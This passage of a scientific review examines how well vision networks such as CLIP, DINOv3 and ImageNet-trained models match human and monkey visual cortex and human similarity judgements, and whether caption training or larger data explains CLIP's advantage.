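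The same order appears in a far larger network, the self-supervised transformer DINOv3, which was trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) used NSD to identify the layer that best predicted each brain region's responses, then correlated that layer's depth with the region's distance from V1. The correlation was 0.38, which is loose, though distance in millimetres is a crude measure of a region's place in the visual hierarchy. In magnetoencephalography recordings of people viewing THINGS images, the order also held in time, with the first layers best predicting the earliest brain responses and the last layers the latest.

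The match between network layers and brain areas does not show that the brain must compute its representations in the same sequence as a network. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly to predict fMRI responses in V1 to V4 and found that such networks can learn representations that do not form a hierarchy (*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*). The layer-to-area match may therefore be partly a result of how engineers build and train vision networks.

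### Labels are not required

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that a network probably needs training on category labels to resemble IT. None of the other models in their study separated animate from inanimate things as IT does, and even a combination of 27 of them reached only 0.17. But those models were either designed by hand or trained on 884 images, while AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million. Labels, architecture and quantity of data all changed together, and the same problem now affects comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet networks.

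Konkle and Alvarez removed most of that difficulty in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022). They trained AlexNet-style networks on ImageNet photographs, some with labels and some without. The self-supervised version learned much as SimCLR does, but it used five altered copies of each photograph and had to distinguish them from the 4,096 most recent images.

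The researchers used voxel-encoding RSA to compare the networks with two sets of fMRI data, one for eight items at five orientations each and one for 72 everyday inanimate objects. The table gives the percentage of explainable variance that each kind of network accounted for.

| Pictures | Brain region | Self-supervised | Label-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated items | Early visual | 88 | 82 |
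| Rotated items | Posterior high-level | 84 | 91 |
| Rotated items | Anterior high-level | 94 | 87 |
| Inanimate objects | Early visual | 74 | 65 |
| Inanimate objects | Posterior high-level | 47 | 41 |
| Inanimate objects | Anterior high-level | 32 | 28 |

In 56 of 60 statistical comparisons, the self-supervised networks did as well as or better than the label-supervised ones. The other four differences were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Yet the self-supervised networks were much worse at ImageNet's own task. A classifier that assigned each photograph the category of its nearest neighbours was right 37% of the time with the self-supervised networks' embeddings and 59% of the time with the label-supervised network's.

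ImageNet may carry category information even without its labels, since people chose its photographs to show particular objects. Konkle and Alvarez therefore trained further networks on other collections, including scenes and faces. The choice of images had little effect, changing the correlation with the brain by less than 0.044 on average. Only the network trained solely on faces did clearly worse, and only in high-level cortex, mostly on the rotated items. However, Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared many more networks and found that the variety of the training images matters.

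The two kinds of network tied, but the results differed strikingly between the two sets of pictures. In the anterior region, the self-supervised networks left 6% of the explainable variance unexplained for the rotated items and 68% for the inanimate objects. The rotated items included both animals and objects, a broad division that networks capture easily. The inanimate set contained 72 household objects, which are much harder to tell apart as the brain does. Neither stronger self-supervised methods, including SimCLR, nor a network trained on video from cameras worn by babies closed the gap. Across all the networks tested, ImageNet accuracy ranged from 26% to 73%, but higher accuracy didn't bring greater similarity to the brain.

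Konkle and Alvarez suspect that the networks lack a representation of overall shape. In the same brain data, the anterior region follows people's judgements of shape more closely than their judgements of meaning. If they are right, captions are unlikely to close this gap, because few captions describe an object's outline.

### What the networks share

If networks with different training match the brain about equally well, they may do so through the same features. Chen and Bonner (2025) tested this idea one dimension at a time in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*.

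1. Take the activations in one layer and discard the information about where in the image each feature occurred.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the layer's responses to about 72,000 COCO photographs. Each resulting component is one dimension along which the network distinguishes images.
3. Using 872 photographs that all eight NSD participants saw, predict the network's values on that dimension from the activations of another network, by ridge regression. Repeat this with every other network in the set. The median correlation is the dimension's universality.
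4. Predict the same values from each participant's fMRI responses. The average correlation is the dimension's brain similarity.

This reverses an encoding model by predicting the network's responses from the brain's. A dimension's universality score is near 0 if only one network has it and near 1 if every network does.

Chen and Bonner applied the procedure to 20 networks that differed only in their random starting values, 19 that differed in architecture, and nine that shared an architecture but had learned different tasks. The tasks included naming objects, solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, and detecting how far an image had been rotated. In each group, most dimensions scored near 0 on both universality and brain similarity, while a small minority scored high on both. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.61 for the first group, 0.65 for the second and 0.68 for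 the third.

Some of this correlation arises because the dimensions along which images vary most are both easier to predict and more widely shared. Controlling for a component's rank lowered the three correlations considerably, to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32, but did not eliminate them. Untrained networks also have dimensions in common, but these resemble the brain much less, so image statistics alone do not explain the correlation.

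Chen and Bonner then reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions and repeated an ordinary RSA against visual cortex. The scores hardly fell, and on average they rose slightly, so the hundreds of other dimensions had been adding almost nothing to the match.

The shared dimensions capture semantic categories as well as brightness and edges. In the next-to-last layer of the nine networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, animals, food and sports. The dissimilarity matrix for these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with one computed by a language model from the photographs' captions. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was 0.00. Networks can therefore learn part of the structure found in captions by solving jigsaw puzzles and similar tasks, without being trained on captions. This makes it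 harder to attribute every semantic distinction that CLIP shares with the brain to language training.

A high similarity score is also weak evidence for any particular theory of how the brain learns, because the features behind the score emerge from almost any training on natural images. Chen and Bonner's networks still differed in how well they matched visual cortex, and many dimensions had middling scores on both measures. Most networks within a group had also trained on the same images, though a preliminary analysis of networks trained on different kinds of photographs gave a similar result.

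Mineault (2026) points out in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that principal components and RSA both give most weight to the directions in which images vary most. A network can have many other dimensions, each with little variance, that barely affect the result. The finding that ten dimensions suffice for an RSA score is therefore solid, but it doesn't show that so few can describe what the brain represents.

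### More accurate networks, no better match

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from IT in two monkeys and found that prediction of the neurons became worse as ImageNet accuracy rose. This reversed the earlier trend found by Yamins and colleagues, in which networks that were better at object recognition also predicted IT better. One network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as another with 84.9%. Self-supervised training made no difference. However, the recordings cover only 95 neurons, all from regions that respond strongly to faces, and only 14 images per monkey.

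The later paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), uses more data. It draws on results from Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their fit to brain and behavioural data. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their fit to inferior temporal cortex (IT) improved until about 70% accuracy, where they explained roughly half of the variance, and then declined. The paper also evaluates hundreds of networks from a standard software library. Of these, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and four did so more accurately. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

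Linsley and colleagues think that more accurate networks rely on different parts of the image than people do. In an online game, participants highlighted the regions of ImageNet photographs they considered important for recognising the object. The researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match came from a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input, which explained about half of the variance. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. Training networks to use the regions that people highlight improved their fit to inferior temporal cortex (IT), so the architectures are probably not the main obstacle.

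The weakness of both papers is that their networks differ in many ways besides accuracy. All the networks from the software library finished their training on ImageNet labels, but some had earlier been trained on captions. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, the network size and the number of training images, from one per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs of everyday things.

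They measured neural similarity by predicting recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT in monkeys. For behavioural similarity, they checked whether a classifier built on the network's features confused the same objects as primates do. They divided every score by its maximum possible value and fitted these curves:

$$
S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1-1.4\,\tilde C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48-0.55\,\tilde C^{-0.16}
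$$

Here $\tilde C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. As computation grows without limit, the behavioural score approaches 1 and the neural score approaches 0.48. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations raises the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.54 but the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. The 0.48 is a share of the attainable score across four areas, based on correlations. Its similarity to Yamins and colleagues' figure of 48.5% of IT variance is a coincidence.

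Networks trained with SimCLR followed the same pattern, so the levelling off does not come from labels. More images helped more than larger networks did. With ten times the computation, the fitted curves predict the best neural and behavioural match from about five times as many images and a network twice as large. This affects comparisons between captioned and uncaptioned networks, because CLIP's larger training set would improve its scores even without language.

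The controlled experiments thus support a plateau more clearly than a decline. Behaviour becomes more humanlike with scale in one group's study and less humanlike in the other's, but the two studies measured different things. A network can confuse the same objects as people do while using different parts of the picture.

Human fMRI gives a slightly more encouraging result than the monkey recordings. Raugel and colleagues compared four sizes of DINOv3 trained on the same 1.7 billion images. Increasing the model's size about fiftyfold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, raised its average correlation with brain responses only slightly, from 0.096 to 0.107. The averages are low partly because they include many voxels outside visual cortex. The improvement was greatest in frontal regions.

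### How much remains unexplained

Networks trained only on images are usually found to explain about half of the explainable variance in the responses of individual IT neurons. Yamins and colleagues' network explained 48.5% in 2014. In November 2026, Mineault gave a similar figure for current networks and saw no sign that larger and more varied training sets would change it.

No single figure describes how closely networks match human fMRI. Konkle and Alvarez's results for one brain region ranged from 6% to 68% depending on the pictures, and the choice of measure matters as much. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with fMRI from ten people watching three-second videos. Its standard was how well activity in one person's brain region predicts activity in the same region of someone else's brain, rather than a noise ceiling. The best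 networks reached or exceeded this standard in almost every region when compared using regression, but showed no sign of having caught up when compared using RSA.

The regression result is less impressive than it sounds, because a network can beat the human standard and still miss much of what a brain region represents. One person's scan is a noisy predictor of another's, while a network's activations contain no measurement noise. Several very different networks also tied for the top score in most regions. V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without captions, scored highest overall, and CLIP was among those close behind.

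## Does training with captions bring networks closer to human similarity judgements?

Networks trained with captions predict people's similarity judgements better than networks trained on ImageNet, at least after a linear transformation reweights their features. But a network trained on about three billion labelled photographs does equally well, so the result doesn't show that language is responsible. A smaller experiment on how people learn categories and rewards provides better evidence for an effect of language, because some of its networks were trained on the same photographs with and without captions.

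### An early comparison of 78 networks

Muttenthaler and colleagues made their comparison early, in 2022, when few caption-trained networks were available. They tested 78 trained networks on odd-one-out judgements of THINGS objects, using an earlier collection of 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy, and the ceiling is 67.2%. Most of the networks had learned from ImageNet labels, seven were self-supervised, and ten had learned from captions. Another, ViT-G/14, had learned to sort photographs from JFT-3B, a private collection, into about 30,000 categories.

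The table gives the accuracy of six of these networks, first with their original embeddings and then with the linear probe, the fitted transformation W.

| Network | Training data | Zero-shot | With linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet, with labels | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet, with labels | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, with labels | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | ImageNet, images alone | 47.3% | 56.4% |
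| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million images with captions | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | 3 billion images with labels | 53.9% | 61.2% |

In the zero-shot column, captions bring no consistent advantage, and this CLIP network scores below AlexNet, which is far older and smaller. The comparison slightly favours the networks trained with ImageNet labels, because Muttenthaler and colleagues used the better of two layers for those networks and a single layer for the others. Captioned networks have a clear advantage only with the probe, where all ten scored between 59.9% and 61.2%, while the ImageNet networks mostly scored between 48% and 57%. An accuracy of 61% is about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling, and 56% is about two thirds.

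Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a separate transformation W for each network on two thirds of the objects and tested it on the remaining third, discarding triplets that mixed the two groups. They then applied the same W to two other collections of human judgements, for which 20 people had arranged 118 or 144 photographs on a screen by similarity. The match with people improved there too, so W captures something about how people weigh features in general. A later paper, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, also uses a learned transformation into the space of human judgements. Networks trained with captions evidently contain more of the distinctions people make than ImageNet networks do, but those distinctions are less prominent in the networks than in human judgements.

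Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated only weakly with zero-shot accuracy (0.099) and with accuracy using the probe (0.22). Networks with different architectures but the same training objective scored about the same, and adding parameters made no difference.

The training objective mattered much more. Two ResNet-50s that differed only in the details of their loss scored 52.8% and 45.8%. Among the self-supervised networks, SimCLR and MoCo reached 47% to 48%, while Barlow Twins and SwAV reached about 42% despite recognising ImageNet objects better. SimCLR and MoCo, like CLIP, learn from mismatched examples as well as matching ones, and the other two don't. Some of CLIP's agreement with human judgements could therefore come from the mismatched examples rather than from the captions.

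More data could explain much of the rest. ViT-G/14 was trained without captions and still matched the best captioned networks. Some of the Vision Transformers came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories and one on a larger ImageNet with about 21,000. The larger set raised the probe accuracy of two of these networks by 6 and 8 points but did not improve a third. Among the captioned networks, more data made little difference. They were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, yet their scores differ by little more than one point. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that still larger datasets would close the remaining gap.

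The study therefore shows that a network doesn't need captions if it has enough labelled photographs, though 30,000 category labels themselves contain a fair amount of language. It can't show whether images alone would be enough, because none of its self-supervised networks was trained on a dataset larger than ImageNet.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) suggests that much of the match depends little on any one kind of training. It breaks the representations of 162 networks into dimensions and measures how often each dimension reappears in other networks, much as Chen and Bonner did with brain data. Networks whose dimensions were more widely shared predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. The more widely shared half of a network's dimensions predicted these choices with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the other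 half. No single factor among architecture, objective and training data could explain which dimensions networks share.

### Which human concepts the networks recovered

Overall accuracy doesn't show what the captioned networks get right. VICE, the model learned from people's choices, describes each object by 45 dimensions, most of which people can name. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions of the same kind, starting with "metallic or artificial", "food-related" and "animal-related", with colours such as white, red and black further down.

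Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, which raises the highest possible score to 100%. They grouped these triplets by the dimension that most strongly links the two objects people paired. If a person pairs a dog with a horse and leaves out a lamp, the triplet probably belongs to the animal dimension.

With the linear probe, the captioned networks and ViT-G/14 were the most accurate on almost every dimension, and their lead was largest for sports-related and royal objects. ViT-G/14 showed this gain without captions, although one would expect such a gain from language, since a ball and a racket look quite different and are related by how people use them. But these networks were less accurate than those trained on ImageNet for outdoor and powdery things, and without the probe the captioned networks were among the worst at vehicles.

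A regression from a network's embedding to each of the most important human dimensions from VICE explained more than 70% of the variance for most networks, including those trained on ImageNet. The fit was worse for less important dimensions, so the extra data or the captions mattered most for concepts that influence relatively few of people's choices.

On triplets where people nearly always agree, ImageNet networks gave a different answer 10% to 30% of the time. CLIP and ViT-G/14 made almost no mistakes on these triplets, even without the probe, so their low zero-shot scores must come from the harder triplets, on which people are less sure.

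### Learning categories and rewards from pictures

People use their knowledge of objects to learn as well as to judge similarity. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks can predict how people learn a rule from pictures.

In the category task, 91 people delivered gifts to two dinosaurs with opposite tastes. Each of the 120 trials showed a THINGS picture, and participants learned after each delivery whether they had chosen the right dinosaur. Each participant had one hidden rule to learn, based on either how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the object was. In the reward task, 82 people chose between two pictures on each of 60 trials and then saw how many points each was worth. The points depended on one of the same three properties. No picture appeared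 twice, so participants could succeed only by generalising.

Demircan and colleagues put 86 networks through the same experience as follows.

1. Take the network's embedding of every picture a participant saw.
2. Before each trial, fit a linear model to the pictures and outcomes from the earlier trials, and use it to predict the outcome for the new picture.
3. Use these predictions to predict what the participant chose.

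They scored the result with McFadden's R²,

$$
R^2 = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}}
$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is a negative log likelihood, a number that grows as the choices people made become less probable under the model. Guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. If a model gave a probability of 0.7 to every choice that a person made between two options, it would score 0.49.

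CLIP networks ranked in the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task. Several of them predicted people's choices better than did the THINGS properties the experimenters had used to build the rules. Text-only language models, which received only the object's name, varied widely in performance.

Here too, the effect of captions is hard to separate from that of data size. Networks trained on more images predicted people's choices better (ρ = 0.52), and the CLIP networks had trained on the most. Larger networks also did better (ρ = 0.48), unlike in the odd-one-out study.

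Demircan and colleagues therefore compared networks that Mu and colleagues had trained on the same 15 million Flickr photographs with the same architectures. At every network size, CLIP predicted people's choices better than SimCLR, and SLIP, which combines the two objectives, predicted them best. This is the most direct behavioural evidence that captions help, because the number and variety of photographs can't explain the difference.

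There are still two reasons for caution. As Demircan and colleagues point out, a photograph with a caption may contain more information than two altered copies of the photograph. CLIP may have benefited from the extra information, whether or not it came in words. The rules in the experiment were also easy to name with everyday words such as "metallic", "food" and "animal". Captions might have given less of an advantage for a rule about curvature or texture.

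It is also unclear how captions helped. Across all the networks, those that best predicted human judgements tended to separate object categories more cleanly and resemble the THINGS properties more closely. However, in the matched comparison, SimCLR scored higher than CLIP on both measures yet predicted human judgements less well. In a comparison like the one Linsley and colleagues made, networks that did well on these tasks tended to match people less well in which parts of a picture they rely on (ρ = −0.48).

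### Visual and semantic dimensions

A common explanation for this is that language makes representations more semantic. On this view, a network trained on images alone groups objects mainly by how they look, and training with captions makes it group them more by what they are or what they are for. People's similarity judgements are mostly semantic, so this change would bring the network closer to them.

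In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared networks with people by fitting the same model, VICE, to the odd-one-out choices of each. They used 4.7 million human choices and computed a network's choices for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 THINGS photographs. VICE gives each object a list of non-negative weights, one per dimension and most of them zero, and adjusts the weights to reproduce the choices. The fit produced 70 dimensions for the main network, VGG-16 trained on ImageNet labels, and 68 for people.

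Two raters then looked at the pictures with the highest weights on each dimension and judged whether the dimension was visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. They didn't know which dimensions came from people. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while VGG-16 had far more visual and mixed ones.

The network's semantic dimensions were also less pure than they first appeared. One seemed to represent animals, but some animals had low weights on it, and cages and mesh had high weights, perhaps because animals often appear behind them. The similarity matrices for the network and for people correlated at 0.55, and a sizable share of the choices on which the network and people agreed were based on different dimensions.

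Mahner and colleagues tested whether the raters had imposed the distinction themselves by predicting each dimension from word embeddings trained only on text, assuming that text should predict semantic dimensions better than visual ones. For the human dimensions, classifying them this way agreed with the raters' labels up to 90% of the time, after allowing for the unequal numbers of semantic and visual dimensions. New participants who attended to the whole image made practically the same choices as those told to attend to the object, which suggests that the instructions weren't what made people judge by meaning.

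The evidence about captions comes from a smaller analysis in which Mahner and colleagues repeated the procedure with ResNet-50, DenseNet, the self-supervised network Barlow Twins and CLIP. All four had more visual and mixed dimensions than people, but the visual bias was smaller in CLIP. This is weak support for the idea that language makes representations more semantic, because CLIP had also seen hundreds of times more images. Mahner and colleagues mention larger and more varied data as a possible reason for the difference. The result does show that 400 million captions were not enough to remove the visual bias.

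A more semantic network would also not necessarily be a better model of visual cortex. Visual cortex groups the cow-shaped mug with animals, whereas people's judgements do not, so training with captions could make a network match the judgements better but the cortex worse.

### Object dimensions in chat models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both long superseded. They asked each model to pick the odd one out in the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. ChatGPT-3.5 received the names of the objects with short definitions, and Gemini received the photographs. They then fitted an embedding to each model's answers to get dimensions they could compare with the human ones, and kept 66 for each model to match the number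 for people.

Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. They also divided some categories more finely than people do. For example, ChatGPT had separate dimensions for fruit and vegetables, for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks.

Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini had a dimension for red or for black, although people have both. For ChatGPT, this is partly because its input was dictionary definitions, which seldom mention colour. Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions of the pictures brought a language model's choices closer to people's. Gemini's input included the colours, but it still rarely used them to choose. Its dimensions included some visual properties, such as roundness and crowding, which may be why it was closer to people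 than ChatGPT was. SimCLR, analysed in the same way, had hardly any semantic dimensions.

These results fit the claim that language makes representations more semantic. Both chat models have a larger share of semantic dimensions than people do and rely less on appearance, while VGG-16 relies on appearance more than people do. Making a network more semantic therefore brings it closer to people only up to a point.

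The comparison doesn't isolate language, because Gemini and SimCLR differ in size, training data and almost everything else. The result also depends on how a model's similarities are measured. Du and colleagues measured them in two ways for Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts images. On 48 objects, the similarities implied by the model's answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those between embeddings in its image encoder correlated at 0.42. Much of the match with people therefore arises between the image encoder and the answer, and it may be weak evidence of how the model represents the image itself. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the two correlations were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.49. Its match with people, even without images, fits the overlap between language and perceived similarity that *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*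 describes.

### Units that prefer one category

A more controlled test adds language to a network while keeping the images the same. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and trained it further on the same photographs. A captioning program, BLIP-2, wrote a caption for every photograph, and a text model turned each caption into a list of 768 numbers. The network then had to name the category and reproduce those numbers from the picture. The loss was

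$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}
$$

where the second term is the mean squared error between the predicted and the actual caption embedding. The factor of 100 keeps the two terms at a comparable size. The extra training left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 76.1%.

Lu and Wang then borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find face-selective patches in the brain. They showed both networks pictures of faces, bodies, places and words, with scrambled pictures as a control. A unit (a single activation in the network) counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other kinds of picture. They used half of the pictures to find these units and the other half to measure how selective the units were.

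The table gives the percentage of selective units in one late layer.

| Preferred category | Original ResNet-50 | With language training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

The network with language training had about four to five times as many selective units for bodies, places and words, and three and a half times as many for faces. But each unit was less specific. Lu and Wang measured this with a selectivity index,

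$$
\text{CSI}=\frac{R_{\text{preferred}}-R_{\text{other}}}{R_{\text{preferred}}+R_{\text{other}}}
$$

where R is the average response. A unit that averages 3 for faces and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5, and one that averages 1.5 and 1 has an index of 0.2. The index was lower with language training, especially in the later layers. CLIP differed from the original ResNet-50 in the same two ways.

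The two findings are compatible because a unit counts as selective if its preference is reliable, even when the preference is small. Language training could make many units respond a little more to faces, which would raise the number of selective units and lower their average index.

Lu and Wang interpret the change as a move towards broader, more semantic representations. The larger number of selective units supports this to some extent, since more of the layer now distinguishes the categories. The lower index is harder to interpret, because a unit that responds to both faces and bodies might have learned that the two are related in meaning, or might just discriminate less well. The experiment didn't test whether units respond to several categories mainly when the categories are related, which would be needed to decide between these explanations.

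The control, the original ResNet-50, received no further training, so some of the difference could come from the additional training rather than the captions. The captions also brought in outside knowledge, because BLIP-2 had learned from a large collection of captioned images. Training a second copy of the network for just as long without captions would solve the first problem, and using captions written by people would reduce the second.

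Lu and Wang didn't compare the network with human brains or judgements, so their results don't show whether language training made it more like a person. The training may have made it less like one in one respect, because its units had weaker preferences afterwards, while the face-selective patches in human visual cortex have a strong preference for faces.

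## Does training with captions bring networks closer to human visual cortex, or is it the larger data?

CLIP often predicts activity in high-level visual cortex better than networks trained on ImageNet do. But most of that advantage disappears when networks trained with and without captions learn from the same photographs, and studies differ on where the rest appears. Much of CLIP's gain therefore probably comes from its larger and more varied data. A serious limitation is that the matched networks learned from about 15 million photographs, and captions may matter more at CLIP's scale of 400 million.

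### The first result and its confound

Using the NSD recordings, Wang, Kay and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP accounted for responses in high-level visual cortex that a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels did not. In their paper, *Better models of human high-level visual cortex emerge from natural language supervision*, they credit the size and variety of the training data as well as the language.

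CLIP was trained with captions and on more data than an ImageNet network, so if it matches the brain better, it is hard to say which difference is responsible. The richer text in captions could also be the reason. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet's labels are all common nouns, while captions also contain verbs, adjectives and proper names.

An experiment by Radford and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the number of photographs from the effect of their content. They trained one ResNet-50 on captioned photographs from Flickr and another on equally many image-caption pairs from CLIP's own collection. A simple classifier using either network's embeddings did about equally well on average over a large set of recognition tests (65.5% for Flickr and 66.6% for CLIP's collection). Radford and colleagues therefore suspect that the main advantage of CLIP's data is its size. But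 the networks' scores differed widely on some subjects. The Flickr network recognised bird species better (47.4% against 35.3%), presumably because Flickr's users photograph a lot of birds, and the other network recognised car models better (50.3% against 31.4%).

This test measured recognition and included no brain data, but it is relevant to the brain comparisons. A training set with many photographs of people, captioned or not, could improve a network's match with the face and body patches of high-level visual cortex without improving it elsewhere.

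Training on more data doesn't always improve the match to visual cortex. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compares how well networks with the same architecture predict the responses of recorded neurons. Networks trained on ImageNet did significantly better than those trained on CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs or on 3.5 billion Instagram images. In human ventral visual cortex, *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) reports an average fit of 0.13 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 0.11 for CLIP's ResNet-50. EfficientNets, which were trained without captions, reached 0.17 to 0.19. Whether CLIP outperforms ImageNet networks therefore depends on which networks and recordings a study uses.

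### Three networks and four sets of brain recordings

Most of the early comparisons used a single dataset, the NSD. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP's advantage holds beyond it, using four fMRI datasets with different images, participants and tasks.

In the first, 26 hearing people named 95 pictured objects aloud. In the second, 32 people who had been deaf from birth or early childhood named the same pictures in Chinese Sign Language. They signed with the left hand so that hand movements would not activate the left frontal cortex, which also contains language areas. In the third, 33 people looked at grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is normally red. The fourth was the THINGS recordings of three people, who only had to press a button when an artificial image appeared among the photographs.

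The three networks were OpenAI's CLIP, the label-supervised ResNet-50 and the self-supervised MoCo, the last two trained on ImageNet. Their shared architecture differs slightly in CLIP, which replaces ResNet-50's final averaging step with a learned pooling layer of 14 million parameters, as Mu and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues took their embeddings from this stage of the networks.

They then searched for places where CLIP explains something the other two networks do not:

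1. Take a ball of brain tissue with a radius of 10 millimetres, centred on one voxel of ventral occipitotemporal cortex.
2. Compute the dissimilarity matrix of the responses inside the ball.
3. Correlate it with CLIP's matrix, holding the matrices of ResNet and MoCo constant.
4. Move the ball to the next voxel, and repeat for all 4,887.
5. Keep only clusters of voxels where the partial correlation is reliably above zero.

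The table shows where this effect of sentence descriptions appeared and gives a laterality index, which runs from −1 (all on the right) to 1 (all on the left). Chen and colleagues count values between −0.2 and 0.2 as balanced.

| Recordings | Where CLIP had an effect of its own | Laterality index |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken naming (26 people) | Left lateral occipital complex; left fusiform and inferior temporal gyri | 0.64 |
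| Signed naming (32 people) | Similar areas, with peaks nearer the midline | 0.68 |
| Colour judgement (33 people) | Left occipital pole | 0.68 |
| THINGS (3 people) | Large areas on both sides | −0.18, −0.38 and −0.17 |

CLIP thus had an effect of its own in every dataset, which is good evidence that the original finding was not specific to the NSD. The effect also didn't depend on hearing or speech. In the areas that responded during naming, it was about the same size in the deaf and hearing groups, and the data were about three times as probable under the hypothesis of no group difference as under the hypothesis of a difference.

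The results agree less well on location. The lateral occipital complex and the fusiform gyrus are high-level visual areas, where one would expect captions to matter. The occipital pole, at the very back of the brain, contains part of early visual cortex, where captions should add little. The occipital pole result is the weakest of the four. It comes from only 14 pictures, or 91 pairs, and the participants saw the pictures in grey while the networks received them in colour.

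A positive partial correlation shows that CLIP captures some structure that ResNet and MoCo miss, but not that CLIP matches the area better overall. Suppose CLIP correlates with an area at 0.15, a control network correlates with it at 0.20, and the two networks correlate with each other at 0.5. CLIP's partial correlation is then about 0.06, although the control network matches the area better. Each network may capture structure that the other misses, which may explain why CLIP has a specific effect in all four datasets here but matches slightly less well than an ImageNet ResNet-50 elsewhere.

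CLIP's contribution seems to involve meaning. Its dissimilarities agreed with people's similarity judgements better than ResNet's, which agreed better than MoCo's. Object pairs that only CLIP placed close together tended to be related in meaning, while MoCo's pairs tended to look alike. Radford and colleagues found the same property when they tried to use CLIP's embeddings to detect duplicate photographs in their data. Pictures of two different soccer balls, or of two flowers of the same species, had almost identical embeddings.

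### Does the effect lean to the left?

CLIP's effect was stronger in the left hemisphere in three of Chen and colleagues' datasets. They treat this as a sign that the effect is related to language, since the language network lies mainly in the left hemisphere in most people. If their index is the difference between the two sides divided by their sum, a value of 0.64 would mean the effect was about four and a half times as large on the left as on the right. The difference was also significant across individual participants in all three datasets. The corresponding effect for ResNet, which was trained only on category labels, appeared on both sides in three of the datasets and was not consistently stronger on either.

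The THINGS data don't fit this pattern, since two of the three participants were balanced and the third leaned to the right. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pattern becomes visible only with enough participants. This is possible, because individuals vary a lot and THINGS had only three.

The difference in tasks could also explain the lean. Two of the three groups that leaned left named the pictures in the scanner, and the third recalled a fact about each object. The THINGS participants had no reason to name or recall anything. Naming engages the language system whatever the state of visual cortex, and signals from the language system could travel back into visual areas. The lean would then reflect the task more than how people see. Recording one large group viewing the same pictures with and without a naming task would help decide between the two explanations.

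### The same photographs with and without captions

These comparisons are still between a network that learned from 400 million photographs and two that learned from ImageNet. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the CLIP and SimCLR networks that Mu and colleagues had trained on the same 15 million Flickr photographs (YFCC15M). They looked for areas where CLIP explains something that SimCLR doesn't.

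They found such areas in two of the four datasets. All three THINGS participants showed an effect on both sides, in the fusiform gyrus and neighbouring areas. The colour judgement group showed one in the right occipital pole, on the opposite side from before. The two naming datasets, with 58 people in total, showed no significant effect.

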